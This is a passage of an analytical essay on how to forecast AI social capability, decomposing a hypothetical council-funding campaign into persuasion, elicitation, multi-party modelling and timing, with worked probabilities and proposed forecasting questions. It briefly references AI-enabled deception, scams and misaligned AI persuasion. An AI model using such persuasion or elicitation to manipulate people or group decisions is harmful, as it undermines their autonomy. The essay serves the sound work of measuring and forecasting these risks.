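Until someone runs that study, a forecaster has no good way to convert a persuasion score into a chance of winning the budget vote. She can still decide which abilities to forecast separately. She could use a single social score, or she could divide social capability by skill, by features of the task, or by components of a plan. Ideally, researchers could measure each part, the parts could improve at different times, and combining them would predict a campaign's outcome.

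### One score or a list of skills

A single score is the easiest to produce, since researchers only have to average the results of existing social tests. Averaging also cancels out some of the noise in each test. As with the general benchmarks that Zhu studied, the average would probably predict results on a new test well if that test resembled the old ones. But if most of the tests measure persuasion, the average will mostly measure persuasion too.

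A total score can also rise a lot while an essential ability stays weak. *A Definition of AGI* compares AI systems with a well-educated adult in ten areas and combines the results into one score, which is 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. It also reports critical deficits in long-term memory storage. If the ten areas count equally, a system with no long-term memory loses at most 10 points, which understates the harm that poor memory did to the Stockholm café.

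*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties and proposes a profile across them instead of a total. The social cognition faculty covers reading social cues, theory of mind, and social skills such as cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. Planning falls under a different faculty, executive functions, along with keeping a goal in mind and suppressing habitual responses. A profile could therefore show that a model's persuasion had improved but its planning had not.

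Burnell and colleagues define planning as formulating sequences of future actions to achieve specific goals, so a test of planning could use a logistics puzzle with no people in it. A model could do very well on that puzzle and on persuasion, and still make the mistake of visiting the library's supporters before the finance chair. Burnell and colleagues treat social cognition as a composite that draws on the other faculties, so they would expect good planning to help with social tasks. But none of their entries under social cognition is specifically about planning through other people or about elicitation.

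To build a profile, researchers would give an AI system and a representative sample of adults the same unpublished tasks, then work out what share of the people the system beats. Many of these tasks don't exist yet. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announces a competition to design tests for the five abilities with the largest gaps in testing, including social cognition and executive functions. Percentile scores would also soon stop showing progress in persuasion. AI already beats champion debaters in text conversations, so a good model would score close to the 100th percentile of ordinary adults.

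Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. The distinction matters for a model like o1-preview, which won the MindGames persuasion task far more often after seeing one worked example. A profile of its abilities might include elicitation, but a resident who didn't know to supply the example would get an assistant that revealed too much before asking enough questions.

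They expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle in complex dealings with people. Both expectations are plausible, but as they acknowledge, researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance. They recommend testing complete tasks as well.

### Features of the task

A forecaster could instead describe the task by how many people make the decision, how many steps depend on each other, and how much information people hide. Researchers can set these features precisely, as Moore and colleagues did when they showed or hid what the target knew and wanted.

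The main problem is that five features with three levels each make 243 kinds of task, so 50 attempts at each would mean 12,150 attempts per model. The effects of the features also vary. A second buyer made it easier for the council to get a good price for its workbench, while the loss of two shippers out of nine ruined one of the programs in the freight market. A model's success rate with nine councillors may therefore be a poor guide to its success rate with seven.

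Task features should predict outcomes well when the new task closely resembles one researchers have tried. They are less useful for predicting how results will change as models improve. If a model fails with nine councillors who all hide what they want, the forecaster learns that the task is hard but not which abilities a model would need to improve to succeed.

### Components of a plan

A division by component would split the campaign into the planner's tasks. Some writers, such as Kastner, already do this informally. Kastner wrote a scenario in which an AI that is superhuman at politics helps a company's CEO gain political power, and later considered an AI that was only as good as the best humans but extremely well informed about what everyone wanted. That separates political skill from information, much of which would have to come from elicitation.

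A fuller version could have five components, with access and reach recorded separately. Existing tests cover some of them much better than others.

| Component | In the park campaign | Closest existing test | Main weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading in conversation | Convincing an undecided councillor | Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments | Targets have nothing to gain by resisting |
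| Elicitation | Discovering the promise to the developer | MindGames persuasion task, hidden condition | The bot answers every question truthfully |
| Modelling several people who respond to each other | Predicting who will follow the finance chair | Full-press Diplomacy | Scores also depend on calculating moves |
| Planning and timing | Reaching the agenda before the grant deadline | Vending-Bench | Scores also depend on pricing and memory |
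| Keeping commitments and records straight | Not promising the same grant money twice | *TradeWar* | Its language-model agents all used one weak model |
| Access and reach | Getting the finance chair to take a meeting | Chen and colleagues' cost per persuaded voter | It covers separate voters, not officials |

Researchers can already measure persuasion well and elicitation fairly well. Diplomacy and Vending-Bench are closer to complete tasks, so a bad score could have several causes. To test the modelling of several people more directly, researchers could show an AI everything nine participants had said to each other, tell it that one of them had just publicly changed sides, ask how the other eight would vote, and compare its answers with the real votes. To test agenda control, they could give the AI each participant's ranking of three projects and have it choose the order of votes.

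There is good evidence that some of the components can vary independently. o3 was good at persuading people but bad at elicitation, and the planning scaffold in PieArena helped some models reach better deals without changing the models. The proposal's biggest weakness is that no one has yet shown that the components together predict success with a group.

Access and reach belong in the forecast but not in the model's score. The same model has far more of both in a popular assistant than in the resident's campaign. They can also change overnight without any change to the model, for example if a platform starts requiring proof of identity.

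Task features are still useful alongside the components because the features determine how many steps of each kind a plan needs. Tests of the components can give a success rate for each kind.

### A forecast with twelve steps

Suppose the park campaign has twelve steps and fails if any one of them fails. In this example, which uses invented numbers, four steps are elicitation, such as finding out what each undecided councillor wants and what the finance chair would accept, and each succeeds 70% of the time. Six are persuasive conversations, which each succeed 95% of the time, and two are matters of timing, which each succeed 80% of the time. The chance that the campaign succeeds is 0.7⁴ × 0.95⁶ × 0.8², or about 11%.

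| Change | Chance that the campaign succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Persuasion rises from 0.95 to 0.99 | 14% |
| Persuasion becomes perfect | 15% |
| Timing rises from 0.8 to 0.9 | 14% |
| Elicitation rises from 0.7 to 0.9 | 31% |

The improvement in persuasion to 0.99 prevents four fifths of the failures in conversation, while the improvement in elicitation prevents only two thirds of the failures in elicitation. The improvement in elicitation still helps the campaign much more, because elicitation originally failed six times as often.

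A forecaster who had only the persuasion score and used it for all twelve steps would predict a 54% chance of success. When the score reached 0.99, she would raise her forecast to 89%, although the real chance would have risen by only three percentage points.

All these figures assume that the steps are independent, which is doubtful for elicitation. o3's failure may have come from a tendency to reveal facts too early, which would affect every meeting. Suppose the assistant elicits what it needs from all four people in 70% of campaigns and learns nothing from any of them in the other 30%. Each elicitation step still succeeds 70% of the time, but the whole campaign succeeds 33% of the time instead of 11%.

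Under this assumption, raising elicitation to 0.9 and raising persuasion to 0.99 both bring the campaign's chance of success to about 42%, so improving elicitation no longer has an advantage. For this kind of forecast, researchers would therefore need to report whether a model's failures tend to occur together, as well as its average success rate per step.

Different components can also depend on each other. The resident may persuade 95% of councillors when she knows what they want, but far fewer when she has to guess. The campaign reaches the persuasion steps only if elicitation has worked, so the forecaster needs the success rate for a persuader who knows what the councillors want. A test in which the persuader knows nothing about the target could give her the lower rate instead.

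The whole result has to be multiplied by the chance of getting access to the people the plan needs. If there is a 50% chance that the finance chair refuses to meet the resident, and the plan can't work without the chair, the 11% estimate falls to less than 6%.

### A time horizon for social tasks

METR's time horizons make progress in software easy to follow, and a similar measure for social planning would be valuable. But the length of a social task is hard to measure. The park campaign takes a year, but the resident might spend only 60 hours working on it and the rest waiting for meetings. Hours of work are a better measure than months, but an hour with a hostile finance chair may be harder than 20 hours of delivering leaflets.

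Skilled people's completion times are also a less reliable measure, because an experienced campaigner may do everything right and still lose the vote, leaving no completion time to record. Chance can also make a 50% horizon impossible. If the regional government cuts the town's grant 60% of the time, nobody can succeed more than 40% of the time, so the park would count as beyond any planner's ability. A fairer measure would be the longest campaign in which an AI does at least as well as skilled people facing the same risks.

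Repeating the task takes many participants because councillors remember earlier attempts, so each attempt needs new people. Testing one model on campaigns of five different lengths, with 30 attempts at each length and nine councillors per attempt, would take 1,350 participants. People could also become more suspicious of AI over the years, which could shrink a model's horizon even if the model hadn't become any worse.

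Counting steps instead of hours would exclude waiting time, but a single horizon could still be misleading. With the invented success rates, and again assuming independence, a plan made up only of persuasion would have an even chance of success at between 13 and 14 steps, and one made up only of elicitation at just under two. For the mixture in the park campaign, the horizon is 3.8 steps. It rises to 4.3 if the success rate for persuasion reaches 0.99, and to 7.1 if the rate for elicitation reaches 0.9. Anyone who publishes a social horizon should therefore also publish the mixture of steps, or give a separate horizon for each component.

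### What forecasters have predicted

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that 421 people answered between November 2024 and January 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, a model that scored "High" or above on persuasion before any safety measures. At the time, OpenAI rated models from low to critical on four kinds of risk, and o1-preview had scored medium on persuasion. The survey's description of persuasion risk covered convincing people to change their beliefs, or to act, through fixed text or interactive content, but didn't mention groups or plans.

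Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median forecast as 40%. The same question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, also shows 40%, but from only eight forecasters. The accuracy of these forecasts can't be checked, because OpenAI dropped the persuasion category before the year ended. A critic objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a category for further research.

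A similar question covered biological, chemical and nuclear risks. OpenAI had redefined that category too, and in May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved, but Epoch AI reports that it resolved as Yes. The forecast could still be checked because OpenAI was tracking much of the same risk under a new name.

The persuasion question was also flawed because it depended on what OpenAI would report as well as on what its models could do. Someone could forecast 40% because they thought a model had an 80% chance of reaching the threshold and OpenAI had a 50% chance of then reporting it. Someone who was certain that OpenAI would report it could give the same forecast if they thought the model had only a 40% chance of reaching the threshold.

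*My brush with superhuman persuasion* describes an experiment on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, that tried to make persuasion decide how a market resolved. The market's owner promised to try very hard to resolve it as No and invited users to argue for Yes. The owner initially put the chance of a No at 80%, but users persuaded the owner to choose Yes after about a month.

The users succeeded partly because of about $4,000 in donations to charity, though the owner thought people might have given roughly half of that anyway. An AI with the same money could perhaps have done as well without being especially persuasive. The owner suggests measuring the cost per unit of persuasion, but admits the unit would be hard to define. The owner also noticed that the harder one side tried, the harder the other side pushed back, and a test with a single persuader would miss this.

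Some forecasts concern the harm that persuasion might cause. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts predicted the cybercrime losses people would report to the FBI. Their median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. Many expected AI-enabled deception to be one of the main causes.

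These forecasts should be easy to check, provided the FBI keeps publishing its figures, but they are a poor measure of skill. If scammers contacted 52% more people and fooled the same share of them, losses would rise from $46 billion to $70 billion, just as they would if each message worked 52% more often.

Recent forecasting questions handle changes to a test more carefully. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduced a survey on topics including benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. One of the survey's questions also appears in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, whose rules allow METR to replace its tasks if the new ones are a clear successor and comparably difficult. A similar rule could have kept a question about persuasion usable if OpenAI had replaced its persuasion category, but it would not have helped when OpenAI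 abandoned the category.

Regulation may provide a more durable source. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code lists four risks that developers must always assess, including harmful manipulation. A forecaster who relied on these assessments would be less affected if one company changed its mind, though companies could still test in very different ways. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the EU's AI Office discussed supplementing pre-release tests with information about real-world use. That might eventually help to measure reach, which laboratory tests leave out.

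### Two questions that would be more useful

Forecasters have predicted benchmark scores more accurately than effects on the world. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. It therefore makes sense to ask one question about a component of social capability, which forecasters have a reasonable chance of predicting, and another about success with a group, which matters more.

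A question about elicitation could be:

> In December 2027, the three general-purpose models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index will each play 200 new hidden-condition games of the MindGames persuasion task against the rational bot. They will get the original instructions, with no worked example and no menu of moves. Will at least one of them win 60% or more of its games?

The threshold is close to the 65% that o3 achieved when it could see what the bot knew and wanted, so reaching it would suggest that having to find these things out is no longer much of an obstacle. Someone should commit to running the games before anyone makes a forecast. Running them should be fairly easy, because the target is a program.

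The question also needs a rule for replacing GPT-4o, which the bot relies on and which may not be available in 2027. The rule could allow any model that makes no more mistakes than GPT-4o did in Moore and colleagues' check. The games should use newly generated proposals so that no model can have learned the answers in training.

A question about groups would have to involve people:

> By the end of 2028, in an experiment with at least 200 simulated councils, will an AI agent get its assigned project funded significantly more often than experienced human campaigners do?

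Each council would have nine people, who would meet over two weeks and earn bonuses for achieving private goals that partly conflict. Members could talk to each other without the campaigner present, and one member would control the agenda. Researchers would randomly assign half the councils to the AI and half to human campaigners, and publish their analysis plan in advance. The AI and human campaigners would have the same contacts, message limits and budget, so that neither could win through better access or more money.

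With 100 councils on each side, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 60%. It would need 1,800 participants, which is a lot of people to employ for two weeks, but Hackenburg and colleagues collected more than ten times as many conversations.

Because the question is about funding, researchers can count funded projects without deciding whether the councillors were persuaded by the AI or deferred to it because it was competent. A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* argues that these are different. Researchers should still have the councillors privately rate the project before and after, because if the AI won votes without raising the ratings, it probably won by planning.

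If nobody runs the experiment, the question should be void rather than resolve as No. Otherwise, a forecast of 5% could mean either that the AI would probably lose or that nobody was likely to pay for an experiment with 1,800 councillors.
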